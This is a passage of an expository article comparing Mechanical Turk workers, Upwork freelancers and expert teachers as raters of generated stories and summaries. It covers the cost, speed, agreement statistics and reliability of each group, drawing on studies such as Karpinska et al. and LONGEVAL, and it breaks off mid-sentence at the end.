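# Crowd workers, freelancers and experts as judges of generated text, compared on cost, speed and reliability

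## How people are hired to judge generated text, and how their work is measured

Human evaluation of generated text means paying people to read and judge what a computer program has written. The program is now usually a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and its output may be a summary, a translation, a short story or an answer to a medical question. Researchers and companies find these judges in three main ways. They post short tasks on a crowdsourcing platform, where many largely anonymous workers accept them at a fixed price each. They hire named individuals by the hour or by the project through a freelance marketplace such as Upwork. Or they directly approach experts whose training or profession bears on the text, such as teachers, translators or physicians. Much of the published evidence about crowd workers comes from one platform, Amazon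 Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026.

Software can also score text, far more cheaply than people can. The older automatic metrics, of which BLEU and ROUGE are the best known, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference version written by a person. This works tolerably for ranking translation systems but badly for stories, which have countless good continuations, and for summaries that put the facts in fresh words. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reviewed twenty years of criticism of such metrics and concluded that human evaluation remains essential, though it was almost as critical of how researchers carry it out. The newer alternative is to have a language model judge the text. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, reports that model judges often agree with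 human preferences but can favour an answer for its position, its length or its likeness to their own output. It still considers human evaluation the most reliable method for subtle or subjective qualities. Researchers also need human verdicts to measure how good a model judge is.

### What raters do

Judges most often give a score. A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5, in answer to a question such as "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?" That question comes from *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). The paper also surveyed 45 papers in which Mechanical Turk workers had judged stories, puns, paraphrases and similar text. Of these, 24 used a five-point scale, and 19 of the 24 labelled only its two ends, so each rater had to decide what a 3 meant. A score alone also doesn't show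 which sentence led the rater to give it.

A side-by-side comparison gets rid of the private scale. The rater sees two texts and picks the better one, which settles which system is ahead but not whether either is any good. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, worked out how many such choices a confident decision takes. Let n be the number of pairs judged and X the share of them in which raters preferred system A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, gives a margin

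t = √( −ln δ / 2n )

where δ is the risk of error that the researcher accepts. System A wins once X − t is above one half. With δ = 0.001 and 338 pairs the margin is 0.10, so raters must prefer A about 60% of the time. Small advantages get expensive quickly, because halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. In the simulation, the average was 338 labels when the better system was fairly easy to recognise and 1,440 when the difference was half as large. (The stated risk holds for one look at a fixed n. A researcher who checks after every label and stops at the first success runs a higher one.)

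In a simulation, giving each pair to a single random worker needed the fewest labels. It took 338 labels to reach a decision that took 722 with a majority vote among five workers. But the simulated workers were all capable and none cheated. With a real crowd, researchers also use second judgments of the same item to identify workers who are not reading the texts.

To judge factual accuracy, raters can use a narrower format, a yes/no check of a single claim. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) split long summaries at conjunctions and punctuation into pieces of roughly one clause each, and asked raters whether the source document supports each piece. A summary's score is the share of its pieces that are supported. One of the training examples is the claim that a character called Lemuel knocks down another called Retief. In the story, Retief knocks down Lemuel, so the right answer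 is no.

Error marking is the most demanding task for raters, who have to find each mistake, mark its place and classify it. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method for evaluating translations, raters also grade each error by severity, and the score is calculated from the severity weights. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an accuracy check of this kind that took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for one 300-word text. It caught kinds of error that the automatic metrics missed.

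### Three ways to hire

On Mechanical Turk, workers chose their own tasks. The client, whom Amazon called a requester, wrote the instructions, set a reward, decided how many workers should do each item and published the batch as Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. Each HIT typically covered one story or one summary. A worker who met the conditions accepted the HIT, which started a timer, and then either submitted an answer or returned the HIT without harm to their record. The worker received the reward if the requester approved the work, and nothing if the requester rejected it. If the requester did neither within 30 days, the work was approved automatically, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure.

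Because requesters paid per task, they had to guess how long a task would take. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Kummerfeld aimed to pay $12 an hour on two language tasks, but workers later reported earning $7.88 to $14.59 an hour on one and $22 to $50 on the other. Most requesters erred by paying too little. That paper and *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) both cite a 2018 study of earnings but give different medians from it, $2.54 and $1.77 an hour, both far below the US federal minimum of $7.25. The 2023 paper rests on a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, with 148 usable responses out of 207. On average, these workers would not start a task for less than $13.72 an hour. Very high pay could also lead to hurried work, as one worker explained that people rush through a well-paid batch before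 others take all the tasks.

Requesters screened workers mainly with qualification filters, which limited a task to certain workers. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the usual ones: the number of approved HITs a worker had completed, the approval rate (the percentage of submitted work that requesters had accepted), the country, and tests the requester had written. The two reputation filters were weaker than they look. Workers with fewer than 100 submissions were automatically assigned an approval rate of 100%, so newcomers passed any threshold unless the requester also set a minimum number of HITs. And because requesters seldom rejected bad work, an estimated 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or above, according to Karpinska and colleagues. A cut-off at 90% or 95% could therefore have excluded few workers.

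Requiring a 99% approval rate did make a difference. When Kummerfeld had workers mark every mention of a given person or thing in a document, fewer than a quarter of those below 99% did it well, regardless of experience. Experience mattered less than requesters assumed. Many requesters demanded 5,000 approved HITs, which workers said took a median of 2.25 months of mostly low-paid work, but Kummerfeld found that requiring 2,500 didn't reduce quality much. Workers thought a 99% approval rate was an unreasonable requirement because rejections often came without explanation.

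Amazon also had its own label, Masters, which it awarded to workers with a long record of success, using undisclosed statistical models. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports that Amazon stopped granting it after 2019. A requester who required Masters in 2023 could therefore choose only from people who had joined at least four years earlier. According to CloudResearch's *Selecting Worker Requirements*, the filter also slowed collection, since most workers did not have the label.

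Amazon charged requesters a fee of 20% of rewards and bonuses, plus another 20% of the reward when ten or more workers did the same item. The surcharge depended on the number of workers per item, so the fee was 20% for three raters on each of 200 stories but 40% for a single questionnaire given to 300 people, which came to $420 in total at a dollar each. The Masters filter added 5% of the reward, and "premium" filters added a flat sum per answer: $0.50 for an age band, $0.65 for a US graduate degree and $1.00 for basic fluency in German. On a task that paid $0.20, the graduate filter cost more than three times the worker's reward.

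Requesters could train workers indirectly. The standard method, described in *Crowdsourcing tips*, a guide from the University of Washington's computer science site, was to run a pilot, read the answers, and give good workers a private qualification that admitted them to the real task. Weak workers received a neutrally named qualification, "PreviouslyDoneMyTask", that kept them out. Afterwards, the requester had each worker's ID number and whatever the worker had typed into the form.

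On a freelance marketplace, the client chooses whom to hire. Krishna and colleagues interviewed candidates on Upwork and gave them a paid test on summaries in which half the clauses contained planted errors. They hired those who scored 85% or better, at $15 to $16.50 an hour depending on each freelancer's usual rate. They paid for the actual time taken, so working slowly and carefully did not lower anyone's hourly pay. They later rehired the freelancers who had experience with biomedical articles for a second batch, and sent five of the freelancers a questionnaire about how they had done the work.

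Researchers who recruit judges directly select them by their credentials. Karpinska and colleagues found three English teachers through their personal networks, each with a degree or certificate in teaching English as a foreign language, and agreed to pay each a flat $125 to rate short stories in an experiment. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed all three and had two of them meet to discuss the stories on which they had disagreed most. They could not have arranged such a meeting with a typical Mechanical Turk crowd. A research group that does not know any teachers cannot repeat this procedure, so the same team ran it again with certified teachers from Upwork.

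As the Upwork teachers show, the route by which raters are hired is separate from their expertise. A Mechanical Turk worker might have been a retired editor, but the requester had no good way of knowing. In the survey of workers, nearly half admitted to lying on demographic questions, and education was among the most common subjects they lied about. So when freelancers do better than crowd workers in a study, the cause may be their training, the interview, the hourly pay, or the fact that someone knew their names, and few studies vary these one at a time.

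### Agreement

If several raters judge the same items, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they give the same answer. It flatters raters who hardly ever use one of the answers, since two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

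A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two raters check 20 claims against a source.

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| **A: not supported** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Raters A and B both say "supported" on 13 of 20 claims and "not supported" on 3, so they agree on 16, or 0.80. A says "supported" 80% of the time and B 70%. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say "supported" on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the claims and "not supported" on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Chance agreement is therefore 0.62, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47.

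If each rater instead accepts 18 of the 20 claims and rejects two, with no overlap in the claims they reject, they still agree on 16. Chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. The fewer errors a system makes, the more lopsided the raters' answers become, so kappa can fall even if the raters are no worse. Kappa is therefore best read alongside the plain percentage of agreement.

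Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters per item. It averages the share of rater pairs who agree on each item (if two say yes and one says no, one pair in three agrees), then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs overall. If three raters answered yes/no items by tossing coins, they would be unanimous on about a quarter of the items, but their kappa would be about zero on average.

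Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles missing answers, which are normal when workers come and go, and it can weight disagreements by distance, so that a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5. This weighting is an advantage for Likert ratings over either kappa in its basic form, which treats every mismatch alike.

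None of these statistics measures correctness, which is how closely the answers match a known truth or a trusted expert's judgment. Three raters might skim 20 claims, of which 12 are true and 8 are false. Four of the false claims are glaring, and all three raters catch them. The other four are like the Lemuel and Retief example, naming the right people but putting the wrong one on the floor, and all three raters miss them. Their answers are identical, so every agreement score is a perfect 1, even though they missed half of the false claims. Only planted errors, or an answer key from someone who has read the whole source, would reveal these mistakes.

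Raters often disagree even when they have read the text carefully. One reader may enjoy a story full of puns and give it a 5, while another finds it tiresome and gives it a 2. Gehrmann and colleagues warn against treating this kind of disagreement as rater error, and it also occurs outside fiction. They cite an experiment in which people marked the most important sentences of a document for a summary, and a majority agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per document. Low agreement on whether a source supports a claim indicates a problem with the raters or the instructions, but low agreement on enjoyment may reflect real differences in taste. In that case, a researcher who discards dissenting ratings to raise alpha loses part of what the study was meant to measure.

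### Cost and turnaround

Advertised pay is a poor guide to what a judgment costs, because platforms add fees, screening takes money, and some answers end up in the bin. A fairer figure is

cost per usable judgment = (N × pay × (1 + fee) + screening cost) / (N × share kept)

where N is the number of judgments bought, pay is the price of one, fee is the platform's percentage written as a fraction, and share kept is the fraction that survives quality control. A judgment here is one rater's answer about one item, even if it covers several attributes. For 200 stories with three raters each, at $0.20 and a fee of 20%, the top line is 600 × 0.20 × 1.20 = $144, which is exactly what Karpinska and colleagues report having paid on Mechanical Turk. If all the answers are good, each costs $0.24. If a quarter of them have to go, the price is $144 / 450 = $0.32, and a paid screening round of $30 would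 bring it to $0.39.

Hourly wages fit the same formula once they are converted to pay per judgment. A freelancer at $20 an hour who spends 90 seconds on a story earns $0.50 per judgment. The platform fee is zero for an expert hired directly. The formula leaves out the researcher's own hours, so it understates the cost of using freelancers and experts especially, because someone has to interview them. It also counts a wrong answer that passes quality control as usable.

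Gehrmann and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a one-point difference between two translation systems on a 100-point scale takes 10,000 judgments, even if every judgment is flawless. At $0.24 each, 10,000 judgments would cost $2,400.

Turnaround is recruiting time plus working time, and the split differs between crowd workers and freelancers. Six hundred judgments at 90 seconds each take 15 hours of labour. Thirty crowd workers in parallel can finish that in half an hour. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could recruit by pressing a button, although every filter reduced the number of eligible workers and lengthened the wait. Three freelancers need five hours each, which they will fit around other clients, and the requester must first post the job, interview candidates and test them. Rehiring the same people for a second batch removes most of the recruiting time.

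### What papers disclose

Using the formula requires knowing who the raters were and what they earned, but most papers don't report this. Of the 45 papers in the survey by Karpinska and colleagues, all published between 2018 and 2020, 35 did not report pay, 32 did not report worker qualifications, and 14 did not report the number of raters. Only 11 mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries, though all the evaluated text was in English.

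Papers that evaluate long summaries also often leave out details of how people judged them. Krishna and colleagues reviewed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 44 that had people judge long summaries. Eleven of the 44 gave no details about the raters. Thirty-three used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed, and nine showed the instructions or the interface. Papers often omit the exact question raters were asked, too. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count of 478 evaluation questions from earlier papers, 65% of which did not appear in the wording that raters saw. Becker and colleagues reviewed literature up to the end of 2025 and still found agreement scores in only a small number of studies.

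The information is also hard to recover later. Two of the 44 summary papers had released their raw ratings. When Krishna and colleagues wrote to teams that had evaluated summaries of biomedical articles, two teams sent some examples, and others replied that they had lost access to the data or that compliance rules prevented them from sharing it.

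## Short stories rated by Mechanical Turk workers, teachers and Upwork freelancers

Karpinska and colleagues had three groups rate the same short stories, using the same questions on the same web form. The groups were Mechanical Turk workers, three English teachers from the researchers' own networks and three certified teachers hired through Upwork.

Two hundred of the stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of some 303,000 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short prompts. The researchers also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, further training on this collection and had it write one story for each of the same 200 prompts. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer, ending on a full sentence. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The researchers did not tell the raters that a machine had written any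 of the stories.

Stories have no answer key, so the researchers relied on a weaker check. Competent readers should score the human stories higher than GPT-2's on everything except grammar, because GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences but its stories soon became incoherent. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) repeated much of the experiment with a GPT-2 model trained in the same way. Its rating form includes a story fragment, evidently GPT-2's, that shows how far the model could stray from a prompt. The prompt is about the last person on earth, who passes the time playing Pokémon Go, but the story is about a five-legged winged bug nearly six miles long.

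### Filters and days

In the first four Mechanical Turk batches, workers rated only the human stories. The first batch had no qualification filter, the second required an approval rate above 90%, the third also required at least 1,000 approved HITs, and the fourth also required workers to be in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand. The approval-rate and HIT-count filters had little visible effect. Average coherence went from 3.92 to 4.07 and then to 3.85, and Krippendorff's alpha for coherence never rose above 0.08. The country filter seemed to help more, with alpha rising from 0.05 to 0.21 for grammar and from 0.18 to 0.27 for relevance.

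The researchers then ran the fully filtered batch twice more on other days, with the same stories but new workers. They launched every batch on a weekday between 11:00 and 11:30 in the morning, Pacific time, so the hour can't explain the differences. On the second day, alpha for grammar fell from 0.21 to −0.03, lower than the 0.08 from workers who had passed no filter at all. Average likability rose from 3.37 to 3.73. On the third day, agreement recovered, but average relevance dropped to 3.46 from the 3.71 of both earlier days. (The appendix appears to contradict this last result, since it lists no significant difference in relevance between the third day and the others. But its pairwise tests for coherence and relevance have almost certainly changed places, because each set fits the other attribute's averages.)

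These swings are about as large as the apparent effects of the filters. Since the researchers tried each weaker filter setting only once, the improvement they credit to the full set may partly reflect day-to-day variation. The evidence for the country filter is stronger. In a separate batch, the researchers kept the reputation filters but admitted only workers from countries where English is not the main language. Those workers gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, both below the averages on each of the other three days.

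High average ratings for human stories are an imperfect sign of careful work, because a worker who clicks 4 on everything also produces a fairly high average. The timing data are better evidence of how carefully workers rated the stories.

### Workers who hardly read the stories

Mechanical Turk overstated how long many workers spent on each HIT, because they accepted several at once in different browser tabs and did them one after another while the clock ran on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between each worker's consecutive submissions. By this measure, one worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story spent 22 seconds on average, with a median of 13. The fastest teacher took about four times that median.

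The researchers set a low minimum for workers, a median of 40 seconds per story. Workers below it supplied 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% by batch. Even with much stricter reputation filters (a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved HITs), such workers supplied 35% of the ratings. Kummerfeld's finding that a 99% approval threshold improved quality therefore didn't carry over to this task, where requesters have little reason to reject careless answers because they look much like careful ones.

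Many of the quick workers were also among those who rated the most stories. Most people rated one or two stories, but a very few rated more than half of a batch, because there was no limit on how many HITs one worker could take. A batch of 600 ratings could therefore depend heavily on a few people, which probably explains some of the variation between days.

Removing the quick workers from the second day's batch raised its average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38 for the same stories. Relevance (3.74 against the teachers' 3.82) and likability (3.67 against 3.69) were also close, and only grammar still differed much, at 4.04 against 4.50. So the slower workers scored human-written stories much as the teachers did. The researchers published filtered averages only for this batch, so it is unclear whether these workers would also have given GPT-2's stories lower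 scores.

### Telling human stories from GPT-2's

Another group of workers, selected using all the filters, rated the 200 GPT-2 stories without seeing any human ones. The table below gives the average score for human stories minus the average for GPT-2's, so a positive number means the raters scored the human stories higher. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
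|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, human stories from day 1 | 0.06 | 0.29* | 0.27* | −0.05 |
| Mechanical Turk, human stories from day 2 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.27* | 0.31* |
| Mechanical Turk, human stories from day 3 | 0.04 | 0.23* | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mechanical Turk, both stories side by side | 0.01 | 0.44* | 0.79* | 0.49* |
| Teachers from personal networks | −0.06 | 0.65* | 1.28* | 0.73* |
| Teachers from Upwork | 0.03 | 0.56* | 1.00* | 0.40* |

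Each day the crowd workers rated the human stories higher than GPT-2's on one or two attributes, but no attribute showed this difference on all three days. A team that had run only the third day's batch would have concluded that GPT-2 matched people on relevance and likability. The abstract's statement that workers "fail to distinguish" the two kinds of text is slightly too strong. The introduction's wording, that workers do not reliably distinguish them, fits these results better.

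Karpinska and colleagues also warn that repeating the task on another day could make GPT-2 look better than human writers. GPT-2 did not score significantly higher on any of the three days. It did so only when its scores from workers in English-speaking countries were compared with the human stories' scores from workers in non-English-speaking countries, and that comparison can't separate differences between the texts from differences between the raters.

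Workers distinguished human stories from GPT-2 stories much better when they rated both stories for the same prompt in one HIT. Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-2, whose relevance fell from 3.44 to 2.70 and likability from 3.42 to 2.99. The human stories' scores on those attributes stayed within the range of the earlier days. The researchers attribute the change to calibration, since workers who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously than workers who also see a coherent one.

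But the side-by-side design also had each worker rate both kinds of story, so a worker's strictness applied to both. In the separate batches, different workers rated each kind, and a strict group rating the human stories and a lenient group rating GPT-2's could hide a real difference. The experiment can't separate this effect from calibration, although the practical advice is the same either way.

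Inattention alone cannot explain how small the gaps were in the separate batches. If 42% of ratings were clicks unrelated to the story and the other 58% came from people who judged exactly like the teachers, the gaps would shrink to 58% of the teachers' gaps, or 0.38 for coherence, 0.74 for relevance and 0.42 for likability. The gaps in the side-by-side batch were slightly larger than all three figures, but those in the separate batches were smaller, and far smaller for relevance.

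Workers still disagreed when they saw both stories side by side. Alpha in that batch was at most 0.20, for the relevance of human stories, and 0.07 or less for coherence. The averages could still separate the two sources because each average combines 600 ratings, which cancels out much of the noise. Ratings like these can show which of two systems writes better, but they don't reliably show which of the 200 stories are good. In translation, where raters have a source text to check against, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that side-by-side error marking and ranking did raise agreement.

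### What the teachers did differently

The teachers from the researchers' networks distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's without seeing them together. They rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. In interviews they said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most crowd workers never rated that many. The teachers spent an average of 87.3 seconds on each GPT-2 story, compared with 69.8 on each human story, because they were trying to work out what the author could have meant. For the GPT-2 stories, they found coherence the hardest attribute to score and relevance the easiest. They suggested that a written rubric and having both kinds of story on the screen at once would have made the task easier.

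The teachers scored GPT-2's stories much lower than the crowd did on relevance (2.54 against 3.44) and likability (2.96 against 3.42). On coherence the difference was only 0.09 (3.73 against 3.82), which is small enough to be chance. Karpinska and colleagues report a coherence difference of 0.38 because they mistakenly use the crowd's first-day scores for the human stories, which were 4.11 for coherence, 3.71 for relevance and 3.37 for likability. The teachers did separate human stories from GPT-2's more clearly on coherence than the crowd did, but mainly because they scored the human stories higher.

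Agreement is a less flattering measure for the teachers. These are the alpha scores for the three groups, with the crowd's first and best day standing for its ratings of human stories:

| Stories and raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories: Mechanical Turk | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Human stories: teachers | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Human stories: Upwork teachers | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
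| GPT-2 stories: Mechanical Turk | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 stories: teachers | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.07 |
| GPT-2 stories: Upwork teachers | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The teachers from the personal networks had a higher alpha than the crowd on only two of the eight comparisons, the coherence and relevance of GPT-2's stories. This is partly because their scores were lopsided, with most human stories getting a 4 or 5 for grammar. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of the human stories, compared with 15.5% for the crowd, yet the teachers' alpha was slightly lower. A researcher who chose between the two groups by alpha alone might have picked the crowd, whose average scores barely differed between GPT-2's stories and human ones.

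Expert agreement, measured by alpha, was lower on machine-written text for grammar and likability, but slightly higher for coherence and more than twice as high for relevance. The paper's introduction also describes this mixed result as a drop. The higher agreement on relevance fits the teachers' remark that relevance was easy to score when a story clearly did not follow its prompt.

The Upwork teachers worked under the same conditions, with a break of a few days between batches, and reached the same conclusion. The researchers report that these teachers agreed with one another more than the first three did. This is true for grammar, likability and the relevance of human stories, but not for coherence or the relevance of GPT-2's stories. With only three people in each group, one unusually strict rater can change these scores considerably. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, three other certified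 teachers from Upwork had an alpha of only 0.05 for the relevance of human stories and −0.03 for GPT-2's.

The published Upwork averages are also slightly inconsistent. The table of ratings lists 4.25 for the relevance of human stories and 4.02 for their likability, while the significance tests list 4.02 and 4.23. The size of the test statistic fits an average of 4.02 for relevance, so the two columns were probably swapped in the table of ratings. If the alpha scores were swapped too, the Upwork teachers no longer have the lead in alpha for the relevance of human stories. A swap doesn't explain the difference in the likability of GPT-2's stories, which is 3.68 in one place and 3.83 in the other. Human stories score clearly higher than GPT-2's on both attributes in either set of numbers.

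The significance tests have a more basic weakness: they treat the 600 ratings as independent, although three teachers supplied them all. The tests can't show that teachers in general would prefer the human stories, which only ratings from new teachers could establish. Chiang and Lee had two more groups of three teachers rate the stories. The first group reversed the original order, rating GPT-2's stories and then the human ones without a break. The second rated all 400 stories in a random mix. Both groups scored the human stories 0.57 to 1.34 points higher for coherence, relevance and likability. The two earlier groups had also scored the human stories higher on all three.

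### Talking through the disagreements

Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers discuss 60 stories over two video sessions of about two hours each. The stories included ten by humans and ten by GPT-2 for each attribute except likability, which the researchers considered too subjective to discuss.

The teachers first rated each story again without seeing their old scores. This ended the disagreement in about 20% of cases, which suggests that one of them had made a mistake the first time. When they still disagreed, each explained their score. Sometimes one teacher knew a fact that the story relied on and the other didn't, or they had read the prompt differently. They also disagreed about slang, which one teacher marked down as bad grammar and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. After discussion they reached a consensus on about 80% of the stories. They still disagreed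 on the rest because one teacher was stricter than the other.

Much of the low agreement therefore came from gaps in the instructions and ordinary lapses, and a rubric that covered slang would have prevented some of it. A consensus score may still be wrong, since one person may have given way to the other. Reaching consensus is also slow. Two teachers spent about eight hours between them on 60 stories, nearly as long as one teacher had needed to rate all 400.

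### What the ratings cost

Karpinska and colleagues argue that experts are "not much more expensive" than the crowd. They put the price of rating 200 stories, with 600 judgments in each case, at $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with their own teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers. The Upwork figure covers only the teachers' pay and excludes any fee the site charged the client.

| Route | Cost for 200 stories | Cost per usable judgment |
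|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, all ratings kept | $144 | $0.24 |
| Mechanical Turk, 20% dropped | $144 | $0.30 |
| Mechanical Turk, 42% dropped | $144 | $0.41 |
| Mechanical Turk, 72% dropped | $144 | $0.86 |
| Teachers from personal networks | $187.50 | $0.31 |
| Teachers from Upwork | $262.50 | $0.44 |
| Teachers at $30 an hour | $393 | $0.65 |

With the average share of hurried ratings removed, Mechanical Turk cost more per judgment than the teachers and almost as much as Upwork. It stopped being cheaper than the teachers once a researcher discarded 23% of the ratings, and cheaper than the Upwork teachers at 45%. Showing two stories side by side was the best value on Mechanical Turk. At $0.35 per pair plus the fee, each judgment cost $0.21, or $0.36 if 42% were discarded.

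The expert prices look too low, however. At their reported speeds, the teachers needed about 8.7 hours for the 400 stories, so $125 works out at roughly $14 an hour, not the "around $20" stated in the paper. That figure may come from the Upwork teachers' $175, which would be $20 an hour at the same pace. A qualified teacher could reasonably ask for more. At $30 an hour, the same reading time costs $0.65 per judgment, 2.7 times the crowd's unfiltered price and 1.6 times the price after dropping 42%. Chiang and Lee paid their teachers a similar amount, $140 for 200 stories, or $0.70 per judgment. The work took at most five hours, so the teachers earned at least $28 an hour.

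The crowd's price also depends on a doubtful wage estimate. Karpinska and colleagues calculated a wage of $14 an hour by assuming 50 to 55 seconds per story, and added that most workers earned more because they were faster. But the paper's average times are 135.3 seconds for human stories and 91.5 for GPT-2's, which would mean hourly pay of about $5 and $8. Those averages probably include pauses, so actual pay is uncertain. A worker who read at the teachers' pace for $14 an hour would earn $0.31 per story, and Amazon's fee would raise the price to $0.37. The teachers, at about the same wage and with no fee, cost $0.31. Much of the crowd's lower price therefore came from paying for less reading time.

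The Upwork ratings took about a week to collect, including the break between batches. Chiang and Lee skipped the break, but their ratings still took over a week from the start of recruitment. Since each teacher did only about nine hours of work, most of that time was spent finding people and waiting for them. Chiang and Lee also gave the same questions to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, which rated the stories in a few hours for less than $5. It rated the human-written stories higher than the generated ones on all four attributes, but the difference in coherence was only 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 in the teachers' ratings.

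### Better-run crowds and better stories

Karpinska and colleagues recommend using expert raters wherever possible. For researchers who must use crowd workers, they advise discarding workers based on observed working time, testing their English, giving them practice stories, limiting how many items each may rate, and showing human-written text alongside the model's. A limit of ten stories per worker keeps any one careless person from dominating the results, but if teachers need 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, few workers will become calibrated under that limit. A generous limit after a round of practice seems a better compromise.

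Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) ran a more careful crowd study in *The Next Chapter*. Each Mechanical Turk task contained five stories to judge and two control stories to check that the worker was paying attention, and they aimed to pay $14.83 an hour. They then had 15 volunteers from their university, 14 of them doctoral students, rate a fresh set of stories from the same sources. For stories based on WritingPrompts, the crowd gave human writers an average of 4.22 for coherence and BART, a small older model, 2.73. The volunteers gave 4.07 and 2.77. The two groups agreed on the overall findings for all three story collections, although each average was based on only 20 stories.

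Mechanical Turk workers could tell good stories from bad ones under the right conditions. Xie and colleagues changed several conditions at once, including the pay, the controls and the number of stories per HIT, so their study doesn't show which mattered most. The ratings weren't cheap. Xie and colleagues paid $3.50 for each HIT of WritingPrompts stories, or $0.70 for each of the five stories that counted. A 20% platform fee would bring that to $0.84, compared with $0.70 per story for Chiang and Lee's certified teachers.

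In the same study, both groups of raters scored stories by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, higher for coherence than the human stories from WritingPrompts. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had cut the human stories off after ten sentences and many lacked an ending. Even so, once a model writes this well, researchers can no longer test raters by checking whether they score the human story higher. The test worked for Karpinska and colleagues because the difference in quality was large, and raters who missed it were clearly doing something wrong. With current models the differences are subtler, and a group that sees none may be right.

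Later evaluations of fiction still use small groups of raters and still find low agreement. *Frankentext* (2025) used three Upwork annotators for each of its two evaluations, one of 30 single stories and one of 20 pairs. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 pieces one at a time, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. Their averages were still informative. Across 50 matched pairs, the raters scored pieces 0.46 points higher for craft when the model got its instructions all at once instead of in stages, and they preferred those pieces in 34 pairs, with 6 ties.

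## Factual errors in long summaries, checked by crowd workers and freelancers

Judgments about whether a statement matches a story's plot can be marked right or wrong, unlike opinions about whether the story is dull. Krishna and colleagues used such judgments to test raters before hiring them for *LONGEVAL*. They took human-written summaries of science fiction stories, swapped a name or added a negation in half of the clauses, and checked by hand that the stories did not support the altered versions. Someone who guessed the yes/no answers would score about 50%.

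Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters label and an approval rate of at least 90% judged 62% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience judged 90% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. If raters knew some of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest, the crowd workers knew 24% of them and the freelancers 80%, a gap of 56 percentage points rather than 28.

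The comparison somewhat favours the freelancers, because the researchers picked the Upwork candidates by profile but required only a 90% approval rate on Mechanical Turk, which excluded almost nobody. It is also unclear whether the freelancers' 90% test score covers everyone who took the test or only those who passed. But the freelancers later scored 93% on another test, in which half of the 100 summaries contained a planted error.

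### What the freelancers cost to find

Krishna and colleagues paid nine freelancers $15 an hour to take the test, and six reached the 85% pass mark. All six had degrees, mostly in English, creative writing or education. The three who later checked biomedical summaries clause by clause received a $30 bonus on top of their hourly wage. The team paid three other freelancers $20 an hour to rate whole biomedical summaries. Two of those had doctorates in biomedical fields, and all three had worked for the team before.

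Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) had used a similar test in *RANKGEN* to hire English teachers and writers, who would choose the better of two machine-written continuations of a passage. The test had 20 pairs, each containing the real continuation of a passage and text from elsewhere in the same document. Candidates had to identify the real continuation in at least 80% of the pairs, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. About half passed.

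The test cost $10 per candidate, or about $20 for each person hired. The main task paid $1 for judging a pair and writing a short explanation, with a $10 bonus after 100 pairs. Over 100 pairs, the pay, bonus and screening come to about $1.30 per judgment, before any fee to Upwork. The researchers paid $0.50 for a simpler choice without an explanation. A requester could have given crowd workers a similar test, and *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) studied this kind of screening.

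### Replacing skill with numbers

The usual argument for a crowd is that several cheap answers can stand in for one good one. If each rater is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

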